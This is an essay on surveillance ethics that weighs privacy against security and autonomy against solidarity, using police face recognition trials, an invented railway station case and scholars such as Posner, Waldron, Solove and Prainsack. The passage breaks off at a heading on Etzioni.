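# Privacy, Security, Autonomy and Solidarity: Weighing Competing Values in Surveillance Policy

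## The four values and how surveillance sets them against each other

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people, or the gathering of information about them, by someone who intends to act on what they learn. Surveillance policy is the laws, rules and decisions that determine who may do this, to whom, with what tools and for what purpose. The British Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) traces the growth of these tools from police photographs (more than 43,000 in England and Wales by 1872) to the first British conviction on fingerprint evidence in 1902 and the cameras that London's police put up in Trafalgar Square in the 1960s. Since 2014, British police have also been able to search their photographs by face using a national system.

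Surveillance tools help police find people who have harmed others. Most also gather information about people who have harmed nobody, so debates about them usually focus on privacy and security. Autonomy and solidarity also become relevant when somebody asks to be left out of the data collection.

### The four values

**Privacy** is a person's protection from unwanted observation and from the unwanted collection or use of information about them. If a shop logs every visit a woman makes without her knowledge, she loses some privacy, even if nobody there pays her any attention. A patient who willingly describes her symptoms to a doctor loses none, because she wants the doctor to have that information. The Home Office accepts that police searches by face may intrude on people whom nobody is investigating, both those whose photographs are in the database and those who happen to walk past the camera.

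**Security** is the protection of people from serious harm by others, as when a guard keeps a robber away from a passenger. The word has other common senses, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. Mordini (2014), in *Considering the Human Implications of New and Emerging Technologies*, traces it to the Latin *securus*, "free from care", and in that sense security is a state of mind. People can feel safe without being protected. Dummy cameras may reassure passengers on a platform without preventing any robberies, while plainclothes detectives may prevent several without reassuring anyone.

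The remaining sense of security is the safety of the state, meaning its territory and institutions. Mordini quotes the United Nations' *Human Development Report* of 1994, which criticized governments for tying security to nation-states and forgetting ordinary people, who worried about hunger, disease, crime and political repression. Through repression, a government can make itself safer by making its people less safe. The UN proposed the term "human security" instead. Mordini objects that this term covers nearly everything people do, so a government could use it to justify emergency measures without end. The narrower meaning, protection from harm by others, avoids most of that problem, provided that anyone who claims, for example, that cameras improve security specifies who is at risk and from what harm.

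**Autonomy** is a person's ability to run their own life by their own reasons, including the ability to refuse. A patient exercises it when she turns down an operation her doctor recommends. Autonomy and privacy often suffer together, but not always. In 2009 the Dutch parliament passed a law that tied passports to a central biometric database. Aaron Boudewijn, a 24-year-old law student, refused to register, and the authorities denied him a passport. According to the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Biometrics*, other rights, including voting, also depended on registration. Boudewijn kept his data out of the database, so in that respect his privacy was intact, but he lost the ability to refuse and carry on with an ordinary life.

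The reverse also happens. Suppose a ticket clerk looks up an acquaintance's journeys out of curiosity, tells nobody and does nothing with what he finds. She has lost privacy, yet she travels where she likes for her own reasons, exactly as before. (A stricter reading of autonomy would count a small loss here too, since she might have travelled differently had she known.)

**Solidarity** is a willingness to take on burdens to help others with whom one recognises something in common. A healthy man shows it by letting a disease register hold his medical records so that doctors can trace an illness he does not have. Philosophers dispute what the common thing must be and whether solidarity can ever be a duty. Solidarity has long been linked with record-keeping. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees point out that public registers for tax, national insurance and epidemiology helped build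 the welfare state. In India, supporters of biometric registration present it as a way for unregistered and illiterate people to claim what the state owes them. The committees also note that registers can be misused, as in wartime Norway, where a "J" stamped in passports was used to identify Jews for deportation.

### How a machine matches a face

Biometric technology recognises people by physical features or behaviour, such as their fingerprints, irises, faces, voices or way of walking. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory bodies of the United States, describes the three steps of face recognition in detail. First, a detector finds a face in the image and crops it, often to a square as small as 112 pixels a side. A neural network then turns the crop into a **template**, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs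 of the same person and different for photographs of two people. Finally, a comparator computes a similarity score for two templates.

Storing a face as a facial recognition template instead of a photograph does not make it anonymous. The National Academies warn that someone can, with some effort, reconstruct a likeness of the face from the template, which can also be used to infer other facts, such as the person's sex. An operator who deletes the photographs but keeps the templates therefore protects privacy less than it may seem.

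No two photographs of a face are identical, so a score is always a matter of degree. The system's owner has to choose a **threshold**, the score at which the system reports a match, and often does so on the supplier's advice.

**Verification** compares one face with one record, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. **Identification** compares one face with many records to find out who the person is. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US legislators, describes identification as the main use in investigations. The distinction matters for privacy because verification tests a claim that the person has usually made herself, while identification can name someone who has made no claim and may not know about the search.

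Police use identification in two main ways. In **live facial recognition**, cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software immediately compares them with a **watchlist** of people police are looking for. In a **retrospective search**, an investigator compares an image from a security camera or phone with stored photographs after the event, usually photographs police took of people under arrest. The Home Office counts more than 25,000 such searches a month on Britain's Police National Database. It also describes a newer variant, a mobile app that lets an officer in the street check the face of the person in front of them.

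Live and retrospective systems go wrong in different ways. Investigators commonly run retrospective searches with no threshold, according to the National Academies. The system returns the most similar faces in ranked order, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human reviewer must dismiss the wrong ones. This puts people in the database at risk, though they may have been nowhere near the crime. A live system does use a threshold, and its mistakes affect people who are present. A **false alert**, which wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the watchlist, can send an officer towards an innocent person within seconds.

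Whom the operator expects to see also matters. NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts an office door, where the person at the camera is expected to be in the database, with a casino that checks guests against a list of compulsive gamblers, where the person usually is not. As in the casino, nearly everyone who passes a camera in a street or station is not on the list, so even a rare error has many chances to occur.

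If the operator raises the threshold, fewer strangers set off alerts, but more people on the watchlist walk by unrecognised. Lowering it has the opposite effect. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, measured both kinds of error using video of 401 volunteers who had each walked about ten times past police cameras in London and Cardiff, among the ordinary crowd. Testers ran the software once with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist, to see how often it recognised them, and once without, to see how often it mistook them for someone in some 180,000 police photographs.

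| Threshold | Walks on which the software recognised a listed volunteer | False alerts when no volunteer was listed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 |

The thresholds are points on the manufacturer's own scale, so 55 does not mean "55 per cent certain". Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminated all 48 false alerts, but the software then missed about one in six listed walkers instead of one in sixteen. The test conditions also made recognition easier. The testers had photographed the volunteers on the day of their walks and asked them not to look down at their phones. Real watchlists hold older pictures, and people who know that the police want them have a reason to hide their faces. The recognition rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in real use, though raising the threshold would still reduce false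 alerts and increase misses.

Better software reduces both kinds of error. The National Academies describe error rates that fell by about half each year in tests with photographs of cooperative subjects. But the buyer must still choose a threshold, and no threshold will tell identical twins apart. The right choice depends on how bad it is to stop an innocent passenger compared with letting a wanted person go by, which no laboratory can measure. The number of innocent people a given threshold would affect can be calculated from the error rates and the sizes of the crowd and the watchlist.

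### An invented station

In an invented case, a city's main railway station has seen a run of robberies and sexual assaults, mostly late in the evening. The police ask the police board for permission to run live facial recognition at the main entrance. The watchlist would include people wanted for violent offences and people a court has banned from the station. Signs would announce the cameras. The system would delete the face of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert, and an officer would review every alert before approaching anyone. Passengers who object could use a side entrance, which is further from the platforms and has stairs.

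Three hypothetical passengers have a stake in the answer. A nurse who finishes work late at night wants the cameras. A commuter who travels at midday has never felt in danger there and does not want a machine to measure her face. A third passenger, a man with no criminal record, looks like someone on the watchlist.

British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, began a closely comparable six-month trial of live facial recognition at London stations on 11 February 2026, with a watchlist, warning signs and alternative routes. An officer checks each alert. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert, but the force keeps the ordinary camera footage for 31 days. The force later announced that it would extend the trial to the Underground (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, 2026), although *London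 expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that the scans had led directly to no arrests. The government intends to introduce a dedicated statute for police face recognition, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

### Two conflicts

When the London trial opened, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected. Its advocacy manager, Matthew Feeney, agreed that everyone wants train passengers to travel safely, but called mass biometric surveillance of law-abiding passengers a disproportionate response (Big Brother Watch, *BBC*, 2026). His objection illustrates the conflict between **privacy and security**, which is about how much protection from observation the state may make people give up in return for protection from harm. Some critics reject the idea of a balance between the two, but most public argument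 starts from this question.

The conflict between **autonomy and solidarity** is about what a person owes to others. Suppose the commuter at the invented station takes the side entrance to avoid the cameras. Her privacy is safe because nobody has scanned her, but the nurse may still have a complaint. The side entrance has to stay open for people like the commuter, and a wanted man can use it just as easily, so her freedom to refuse leaves the nurse with somewhat less protection. The question is whether the commuter owes it to the nurse to walk past the cameras, or may decline for reasons of her own, as she may decline to give blood. Much the same question would arise over a disease register, where no criminal is involved.

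Jacobsen (2019) writes in *New Report on the Societal Ethics of Biometric Technologies* that debate about biometrics has mostly dealt with the privacy, autonomy, welfare and security of individuals, and has paid less attention to social bonds such as trust, belonging and mutual care. Privacy and security can conflict within a single person. The nurse, for example, may want to be both unobserved and safe at midnight. A conflict between autonomy and solidarity requires at least two people with some tie between them.

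Changing the facts of the invented case shows that neither conflict reduces to the other. If the software never erred and discarded everything instantly, nobody would learn anything about the commuter. She would have little privacy complaint left, but she might still refuse, and the nurse might still think she should not. If instead every passenger ran exactly the same risk of assault, nobody would have to bear a burden mainly for someone else's sake. The nurse's claim on the commuter would weaken, but each of them would still have to decide how much observation her own protection is worth.

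Officials who confuse the two conflicts tend to offer the wrong remedy. Deleting images quickly addresses a privacy concern but doesn't help someone who wants the right to refuse surveillance. Offering a route that avoids the cameras respects refusal but may weaken the protection that justified them. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees observe that privacy and consent often both yield to appeals to collective goods such as "security" and "societal value". Such an appeal makes two claims, that people will be safer and that they owe one another the sacrifice, and each needs its own argument.

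Solidarity can also be a reason to oppose the cameras. If a man is stopped repeatedly for everyone else's safety because he resembles someone on the watchlist, the other passengers may owe him a higher threshold, or perhaps an end to the scheme.

The hypothetical police board should therefore begin by stating both conflicts, including who would be protected, from what, and who would be asked to give something up. It then has to estimate the cameras' benefits and burdens, identify who would bear the burdens, and find out what passengers and residents would accept. Even with good answers, it will find that the four values yield no single consistent policy. It must still weigh them, and can do so using the proportionality test, a legal procedure for deciding in stages whether an interference with a right is lawful, useful, necessary and not excessive. After that, the board has to decide who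 may authorise the cameras and which uses to forbid outright, and then how to supervise the power, correct mistakes in its use and end it.

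## Stating the conflict between privacy and security

Most people who argue about surveillance describe a trade-off, in which getting more of one value means accepting less of another. Surveys have tested whether ordinary citizens also think this way. Scholars usually write about liberty, which is broader than privacy and includes, for example, freedom from detention, but their arguments mostly apply to privacy too. Sætra (2022), in *The ethics of trading privacy for security*, points out that surveillance technology seems to let a state gain security by reducing only privacy, since it can watch people without locking anyone up. He thinks this is an illusion, because on almost any serious account of liberty, a person who loses privacy also loses some liberty.

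### The trade-off view at its strongest

*Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) gives the most careful defence of the trade-off, using an idea from welfare economics. Each policy a government could adopt provides a certain amount of security and liberty. Some policies are wasteful, because another policy would provide more of one value and no less of the other. The remaining policies form a frontier. A government on the frontier can't gain security without giving up some liberty, or gain liberty without giving up some security.

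The thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's test of face recognition software form a small frontier of this kind. Police who lowered the setting from 63 to 60 would recognise listed people on four more walks in every hundred, but would also get two false alerts. Better software would move the whole frontier outwards, and a force using a camera with a dirty lens would fall short of it.

Posner and Vermeule want a government to choose the point on the frontier where the combined benefit of liberty and security is greatest. They argue that people value security more after an attack, so a sensible government restricts some liberty and restores it when the danger passes. This assumes that the two benefits can be added together, which many philosophers deny.

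Their second claim is that in an emergency, judges should uphold what the government does as long as it has any rational basis. In the passages that Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) reprinted, they argue that judges have limited information and expertise, so nobody should expect them to choose better security policies than the government does. To critics who fear that panicking officials will exaggerate the danger, they reply that fear can also overcome officials' inertia, and that judges panic too. To the worry that a majority will sacrifice a minority's liberty for its own safety, they answer that majorities might just as well demand too much liberty, and that the drawbacks of close judicial review are too great in an emergency. They also deny that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, since they find no evidence of this in American history.

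The answer about minorities is the weakest of these. Voters who will never face detention have an obvious reason to want too much security, since other people would be the ones detained, but it is much harder to see why they would insist on too much liberty for those people.

One can accept the frontier and still reject deference to the government. The case for deference depends on the government making no systematic errors, caring about everyone's welfare and being as ready to restore liberty as to cut it. In *Foolish Deference*, Huq (2007) doubted that the Bush administration met these conditions. He saw mounting evidence of negligence, and noted that the White House had an interest in presenting the fight against terrorism as a continuous crisis. If courts must defer in emergencies and the government decides what counts as an emergency, the government can obtain deference whenever it likes.

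A British case shows that judges can spot inconsistencies in security policy without needing secret intelligence. After September 2001, Parliament let the government detain foreign nationals suspected of terrorism indefinitely, without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Nearly all the judges accepted the government's word that an emergency existed. But the government was not detaining British suspects in this way, and the judges could not see why it had to detain foreign suspects if it could manage British ones by other means. Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, treats the case as one where the government could have restored liberty without reducing security. That probably goes too far, since detaining some dangerous people may help even while others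 are free.

In any case, the invented police board could not claim this kind of deference, because a run of robberies and assaults at a station, though serious, is not a national emergency.

### How close is the frontier?

Posner and Vermeule concede that a government short of the frontier can have more of both values, but they think advanced democracies rarely miss such chances. As evidence, they observe that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) seldom joins pro-security groups in opposing a policy. One would expect such alliances if governments often missed chances to improve both.

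Macdonald replies with the example of American ports. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and inspectors left 95 per cent of them unchecked. Officials had accepted 5,000 companies onto a cargo security programme but had vetted only 597. Inspecting more containers would take money and time but would hardly affect anyone's liberty.

He also finds a problem with the evidence about the ACLU. Posner and Vermeule themselves complain of "libertarian panics", in which campaigners exaggerate threats to liberty. Their example is the ACLU's attack on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave the government a power to obtain business records. They argue that section 215 may have protected suspects better than the practice before it. If campaigners can misjudge a law that badly, their failure to form a coalition is poor evidence that no better policy exists.

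Vermeule (2014), in *Security and Liberty*, answers that examples like the ports don't contradict the thesis, because they fall short of the frontier and the thesis concerns only what happens at it. He thinks everyone should accept the thesis as common ground. His logic is right, but it establishes little. As Wittes (2011) observes in *Against a Crude Balance*, if governments have plenty of room to improve before they reach the frontier, the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that liberty and security sometimes conflict and sometimes don't. The police board can't use it to find out whether its own station is on the frontier, and would have to examine the lighting and the staff rota instead.

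More intrusive powers may even make people less safe. The FBI's requests under national security letters, which let it demand records without first going to a judge, rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to 56,000 in 2004. After a warning of an attack on Las Vegas at New Year 2004, agents collected guest lists from the casinos. Macdonald asks whether they would have pursued better leads under a stricter rule. He offers no measurements, so this is only a plausible guess. The same thing could happen at the station, where an officer busy with an alert about a shoplifter can't respond to one about a rapist.

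A pair of scales, with liberty in one pan and security in the other, is a worse image than the frontier. Macdonald takes it from a book by Judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, and tests it with numbers. Suppose twelve units of liberty and twelve units of security each bring twelve units of welfare. After an attack, people need more security to feel equally well off, so the twelve units of security now bring only six. The scales tip towards liberty, which supplies two-thirds of total welfare. If a clumsy law then cuts liberty to six units and security to eight, liberty brings six units of welfare and security four, so the pans are closer to level. Anyone who took the scales literally would have to welcome this law, even though it leaves people both less free and less safe.

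### Whose liberty, and whose safety?

In a 2003 article on the image of balance, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked who "we" are when we give up some of our liberty for our safety. His worry, as Macdonald summarises it, is that anti-terrorism laws restrict a small part of the population, often members of ethnic minorities already presumed to be offenders, while most people who feel safer give up almost nothing.

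The three passengers at the invented station differ in the same way. The nurse gains most, the commuter gives up a little privacy and gets little for it, and the lookalike bears most of the burden. The statement "Passengers will give up some privacy for their safety" doesn't describe any of them very well.

A defender of the trade-off can accept all this and add up the gains and losses for each group separately. Posner and Vermeule's ideal government already has to consider the welfare of the whole population. So far, Waldron has shown only that the usual statement of the trade-off is incomplete.

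He made a more basic point about rights in a 2007 essay: "Rights are supposed to restrict trade-offs, not be traded off themselves." A right guarantees a limit on what others may demand of a person, however much they would gain by demanding more. If officials can weaken that limit whenever the gain is large enough, the person never had a guarantee.

One reply is that victims of crime have rights too, so there are rights on both sides. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) considers the related question of whether people can enjoy any right without security. If they can't, it makes no sense to be brave and risk security for the sake of rights. The nurse's freedom to travel is worth little to her if she is too afraid to use the station after dark. But this shows at most that people need a certain amount of security, not that every further increase outranks every right.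 A city with a crime problem at one station is very different from a place where no right is worth anything.

Waldron's last objection is that even if every gain in safety requires some loss of liberty, we cannot infer that every loss of liberty improves safety. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Wittes quotes, argues that only two or perhaps three changes had improved airline security since 2001: stronger cockpit doors, passengers who know they must fight back and possibly armed marshals on board. He dismisses the measures that affected privacy as "security theater". Officials might reply that nobody can prove in advance that a new measure will work, especially against something as rare as a terrorist attack. That reply is weaker for the police board, because robberies at a busy station are common enough to count.

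The board also has to decide what counts as a gain in security. Waldron (2012), in *Safety and Security*, thinks a low risk of injury is only part of security. People also want to be free of fear and sure enough of their safety to make plans. But he warns that many Americans might fear terrorism as if they lived in a far more dangerous country, and that perhaps only jailing innocent young Muslim men would calm them. It would be safer for the board to list reassurance separately from protection, so that nobody can present one as the other.

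### "Nothing to hide"

Many people feel they would lose nothing under surveillance because they have done nothing wrong. Daniel Solove, an American privacy lawyer, asked his blog readers for replies to this argument and received many, including "So do you have curtains?" In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, Solove (2007) thinks such replies defeat only the crudest version of the argument.

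A stronger argument for surveillance is that a programme gives a few facts, such as which numbers a person has dialled, to a few officials or perhaps only to a computer. Law-abiding people will rarely find those facts embarrassing. Preventing a terrorist attack matters enormously, so on this view security outweighs whatever small interest they have in keeping the facts to themselves. Richard Posner adds that a computer can't invade anyone's privacy by sifting data, because it is not sentient, and that it keeps most of the data away from human eyes.

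Solove answers that the "nothing to hide" argument assumes privacy is only about hiding bad things. People also need privacy to speak freely and to associate with whom they like, as he argued in a later essay summarised in IAPP's *Nothing to Hide Argument Flawed* (2011). Officials can also harm people who have no guilty secrets by combining harmless facts into a revealing picture, using those facts for a new purpose, or refusing to let people see and correct their own records.

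They can also be wrong. Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, had nothing to hide. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched his fingerprint to one from the investigation, and a secret court authorised electronic surveillance of him. The FBI later admitted that it had no real evidence linking him to the attack. The lookalike at the invented station would similarly have good reason to fear the cameras, even though he has done nothing wrong.

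Sætra disagrees with Richard Posner about surveillance by machines, arguing that people restrain themselves when they feel watched, whoever or whatever is watching. Sætra mentions findings that even a poster of a pair of eyes reduces anti-social behaviour. This is some evidence that being watched changes what people do. But police want to reduce anti-social behaviour, so it does not yet show that cameras inhibit anything lawful.

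Solove's other main point is that people often compare the wrong options. In *Nothing to Hide* (2011), the book that grew out of his essay, he argues that the choice is often between surveillance with oversight and surveillance without it. Privacy should then be weighed only against the security lost through oversight, such as the delay while a judge reads a warrant application. For example, in December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the National Security Agency had been tapping Americans' phone calls without warrants. The agency could have listened with warrants, but defenders asked whether privacy mattered more than catching terrorists, as if the only alternative were not to listen at all.

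That loss is sometimes real. Applying to a judge takes time, and if officials publish their rules, a suspect can study them. Posner and Vermeule would add that the judge may know too little to decide well. But at the station, requiring a senior officer to approve each name on the watchlist would take the police a few minutes and could spare many people a pointless stop. The weakness in Solove's approach is that it suits people who object to uncontrolled surveillance better than people who object to surveillance itself, such as the commuter, who doesn't want a machine to measure her face even if it is carefully audited.

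### Privacy as a collective good

One of Solove's readers complained that "I have nothing to hide" really means "I don't care what happens, so long as it doesn't happen to me". The political scientist Priscilla Regan had already developed a theory along these lines in *Legislating Privacy* (1995), which studied why the US Congress had been so slow to protect privacy. Supporters of privacy laws presented privacy as an individual right, while opponents appealed to society's interest in catching criminals or running the government efficiently. Privacy tended to lose because one person's interest looks small beside everyone's.

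Regan argues that privacy is also a social good, for three reasons. Nearly everybody wants some privacy. Democracy depends on it, because people must be able to meet and discuss politics without the government listening. And one person can hardly have privacy unless others do too, since the same systems handle everyone's information.

Her argument corrects a common error, which is to compare one person's loss of privacy with everyone's gain in safety. If 50,000 people a day pass through the invented station, the board should compare one passenger's loss with one passenger's gain, or all the passengers' losses with all their gains. Part of the loss may be to the city as a whole rather than to any individual. With cameras at every station, people can no longer catch a train to a demonstration without identifying themselves to the police, and the city has lost something even if no passenger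 can point to an injury.

Security is also a collective good, so Regan has not shown that privacy should outweigh it. A defender of the trade-off could accept her whole argument and give privacy more weight. But the board would then at least be comparing one collective good with another.

### Two opposite attacks on "balance"

Neocleous (2007) argues in *Security, Liberty and the Myth of Balance* that liberals have never weighed liberty and security evenly, because they put security first even though they talk as though liberty were their first value. They therefore have no firm basis for resisting demands for more security. He wants people to criticise the concept of security itself, and thinks it is a mistake to try to design a more radical security policy.

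Waldron's observation about Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, gives this charge some support. Hobbes thought security was the whole point of setting up a state, yet he said very little about what it meant. People can use a value that important and vague to justify almost anything. Still, the nurse needs protection from an attacker whatever liberals have thought, and the board can't learn from Neocleous's critique how to provide it. Requiring everyone to say who needs protection, and from what, would meet part of his concern.

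Wittes complains of nearly the opposite, that talk of balance makes people too suspicious of government power. He begins with Benjamin Franklin's remark that people who give up essential liberty for a little temporary safety deserve neither. Franklin wrote it in 1755, apparently for the Pennsylvania Assembly, which wanted to tax the Penn family's land to defend the frontier against French and Indian attacks. The governor, whom the family had appointed, kept vetoing the tax. The family later offered cash for defence if the Assembly would admit it had no power to tax them. So the liberty Franklin did not want to give up was a legislature's right to govern itself, including its right to raise money for security.

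Wittes calls the relationship between liberty and security a "hostile symbiosis", in which each depends on the other and can also threaten it. In his view, critics such as Schneier recognize that a loss of liberty may bring no safety, but few recognize that some government surveillance makes people freer. One exception is the legal scholar Laura Donohue, who suggests that biometric tracking could prove that a suspect was nowhere near a robbery. The historian and lawyer Philip Bobbitt warns against simply comparing liberty before and after the government gains a new power. Britons had fewer rights in 1940 than in 1936, but he says their rights in 1940 should be compared with those they would have had that year if their government had let Hitler do as he liked in Europe.

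Bobbitt's comparison is the right one. If fear of the station makes the nurse give up her late shifts, and cameras would bring her back, the cameras add to her liberty. But somebody has to guess what would have happened otherwise, and that person is often the official who wants the new power. Donohue's point also has an awkward consequence for the hypothetical system, which deletes every face that doesn't match. Deletion protects passengers' privacy but destroys a record that might have cleared one of them.

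### Dignity and the promise of having both

A chapter of *Ethics of Security and Surveillance Technologies*, Opinion 28 of the European Commission's ethics advisers (European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2014), describes two common versions of the trade-off. In the first, the state has to protect its citizens, and they must give up some freedom in return. President Obama gave this version in June 2013, when he said that nobody can have both 100 per cent security and 100 per cent privacy. The second version is economic, and treats privacy as an obstacle to the jobs and growth that personal data promises. As early as 1999, Scott McNealy, then head of the computer company Sun Microsystems, told people that they had no privacy anyway and should get over it.

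The European Group distinguishes the two stories by whether people can refuse. They generally can't refuse security measures, but they can in principle refuse an online service. As the service spreads, refusing it comes to mean staying out of ordinary social life. The loss of privacy then looks unavoidable, although governments could have regulated the companies and chose not to. Both stories could apply at the station. If the shops there asked to use the cameras to count their customers, a measure introduced to protect the nurse would also earn money for the landlord. The Group's questions would then be useful: "who gains, who loses, who decides, who knows?"

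The Group also insists that nobody may trade away human dignity, which it calls the core principle of European morality. By contrast, it accepts that privacy and data protection are not absolute rights, and that European courts weigh them against other rights under their own rules. Dignity is hard to apply as a principle because, as the Group admits, the word has many meanings and none of them captures all of it. The Group does conclude that the state respects citizens' dignity by treating them as people who can understand its laws, so it must explain whom it has singled out and why. The police in the invented case would therefore have to publish their criteria for the watchlist, but the board still couldn't determine from this principle whether it may scan the commuter's face in the first place.

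The Group recommends putting rights in order of priority, which may vary with the context, instead of trading them. The right that comes second still gives way, and the Group concedes that some kind of weighing seems unavoidable. But its approach differs from trading by placing the burden of proof on states and companies. The Group wants them to show in public, before they introduce surveillance, that it is necessary, effective and proportionate and that no better alternative exists.

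Some engineers and regulators think good technology can avoid the conflict. **Privacy by design** means building privacy protection into a system from the start, for example by making the data anonymous. Its best-known advocate, Ann Cavoukian, then the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, promised a "positive-sum" result in which people get both privacy and security in full.

Sætra imagines a compulsory phone app for tracing infections. Each phone keeps its own list of nearby phones for 14 days. The government never sees the list and gets only anonymous data about people's movements. The app takes away no privacy if privacy means control over the use of one's personal information, but everyone loses some if it also means being able to escape observation, because nobody may switch the app off. So whether a design gives people both privacy and security in full can depend on how narrowly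 the designer defined privacy.

The European Group sees great promise in such designs but doubts that they remove the need to choose. Somebody still has to decide how much privacy protection is enough and how much security to give up for it. If the supplier says that no choice was necessary, engineers have made the choice in private and citizens have lost the chance to debate it. The Group also fears that people will feel safer than they are. At the hypothetical station, instant deletion is a real improvement, but whoever set the threshold also decided roughly how many innocent passengers the police would stop.

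### Three ways to put the question at the station

Suppose that three people address the invented police board and that each suggests a different question.

The police chief asks how much privacy passengers should give up for safety. The board discusses when to run the cameras and how high to set the threshold, and it might settle on running them only in the evening with a high threshold. It never discusses better lights in the underpass or two more guards on the platform. Those measures would cost money but take no one's privacy, so they are not part of the trade the chief has offered. Macdonald complains that people who talk about balance leave no place for the question of how to spend money. The board also doesn't notice that one man may bear most of the burden.

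A civil liberties lawyer asks whether the police may scan people whom they don't suspect of anything. This is a good question, because if the answer is no, the board needn't estimate any gains. But it mostly leaves out the nurse, and it calls for a yes or a no. A board that says no may also rule out narrower options, such as searching ordinary footage for a face after somebody reports an assault. Members who say yes may think they have finished, even though a watchlist of ten dangerous men is very different from one of ten thousand petty offenders.

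The camera supplier asks how to build a system that protects both privacy and security. The engineers propose instant deletion, encryption and a log of every search, all worth having. By now everyone assumes there will be a system, so the board never considers doing without one or trying patrols first. It treats the commuter's refusal as a fault that the next version will correct.

The board would do better to ask first what would reduce robberies and assaults at this station late in the evening, and what burdens each measure would impose and on whom. It could then compare guards, lights and cameras on equal terms. These questions don't cover whether the police should have the power to identify everyone in a crowd at all, however well they use it at one station, so the lawyer still has to raise that with the board.

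### When a real trade-off remains

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the board has asked these questions, because it finds that the cameras don't work or that something else works as well. Oversight and better design will reduce others. A real trade-off remains when the protection comes from observing people in ways they don't want.

Live facial recognition, unlike brighter lights, depends on knowing who people are. However it is designed, the software has to measure the commuter's face to establish that she is not on the watchlist. Mass surveillance against terrorism is a purer case. In Sætra's idealised version, the state collects data about everybody and searches it for patterns that might reveal an attack in preparation. If that worked, it would work because the state had looked at people it had no reason to suspect.

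The choice of threshold is another real trade-off, at least until the police buy better software. The board may still decide that the cameras are worth it, but it should state the trade-off in terms that someone could check. For example, it could estimate how many more violent offenders the police would find each year by scanning everyone at the main entrance between nine and midnight, with the lights and guards already in place. It could set that against how many thousand faces the system would measure each night and how many innocent people officers would stop, some of them more than once.

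## Stating the conflict between autonomy and solidarity

Other passengers may tell the commuter who avoids the cameras that she is letting them down. They are assuming that people owe one another some of their data, or at least their cooperation when someone collects it. Much of the debate about this duty comes from medicine, where researchers need records from healthy people as well as sick ones.

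*Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* (Mittelstadt, Benzler et al., 2018) reviews four arguments for a moral duty to contribute. The first is that people should prevent harm to others when they can. The second is that those who benefit from medical knowledge without adding to it free-ride on those who do. The third is that medical knowledge is a public good, like street lighting, so nobody gains much by contributing alone, and a society may have to make people contribute, as it does with taxes. The fourth, made by Ruth Chadwick and Kåre Berg in 2001, is that solidarity itself creates a duty to help research that could be crucial to other people's health.

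Not all of these arguments work in the hypothetical station case. The duty to prevent harm has no obvious limit, since there is always another study to join or another camera to walk past. The charge of free-riding hardly applies to the commuter, who travels at midday and benefits little from the cameras. The argument from solidarity is more promising because it can apply to someone who gets nothing in return.

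Even where a duty exists, its strength varies. Mittelstadt and colleagues rate the duty to share existing data as strong when a threat is imminent and the research could plausibly help, and as weak when the research serves a future purpose and probably won't help. They also distinguish moral duties from legal ones, since a person may be wrong to refuse even when the state has no right to compel her.

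### Solidarity at three levels

Prainsack and Buyx (2011), in *Solidarity*, a study for Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, define solidarity as "shared practices reflecting a collective commitment to carry 'costs'" in order to help others. They specify practices because feelings are not enough. An air passenger who realises that the woman beside her will also miss her connection feels only sympathy, but she shows solidarity if she lends the woman her phone to rearrange the journey, even though the "cost" is tiny.

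The phone belongs to the lowest of their three levels, where one person helps another because she sees that they are alike in a way that matters in the situation. At the middle level, helping has become normal in a group, as when patients with the same disease share information and raise money for research. At the highest level, contracts or laws formalize the practice, as in a welfare state.

According to Prainsack and Buyx, the higher levels always grow out of the lower ones. A law can outlive the habits that produced it, but it cannot count as solidarity if no such habits ever existed. The police board therefore couldn't create solidarity by ordering everyone to walk past the cameras. It would first need some evidence that passengers already go to some trouble to keep each other safe, such as by waiting on the platform with a stranger who is being followed.

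The commuter must also see herself as being in the same position as the nurse. She might, since both use the station and anyone can be robbed. But most of the attacks happen late in the evening, when she is at home, and Prainsack and Buyx find that such differences in risk matter a great deal. In a pandemic, they argue, a government can't assume that people at low risk will accept a vaccine's side effects out of solidarity with people at high risk. The government may still have good reason to vaccinate them, but that reason would be its duty to protect the most vulnerable.

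This distinction affects what the board can say about scanning the commuter. The city's duty to protect the nurse may justify the scanning, but the board would then have to defend it as something the board imposes on the commuter, and could not present it as her contribution.

Prainsack and Buyx don't claim that solidarity is always good. A man who joins a separatist army may be acting out of solidarity, and welfare states often exclude immigrants. A weakness of their account is that it seems to excuse people with narrow sympathies. If the commuter thinks she has nothing in common with people who work nights, she has no solidarity with them, and the nurse has no argument from their account to use on her.

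### Etzioni's case for less privacy

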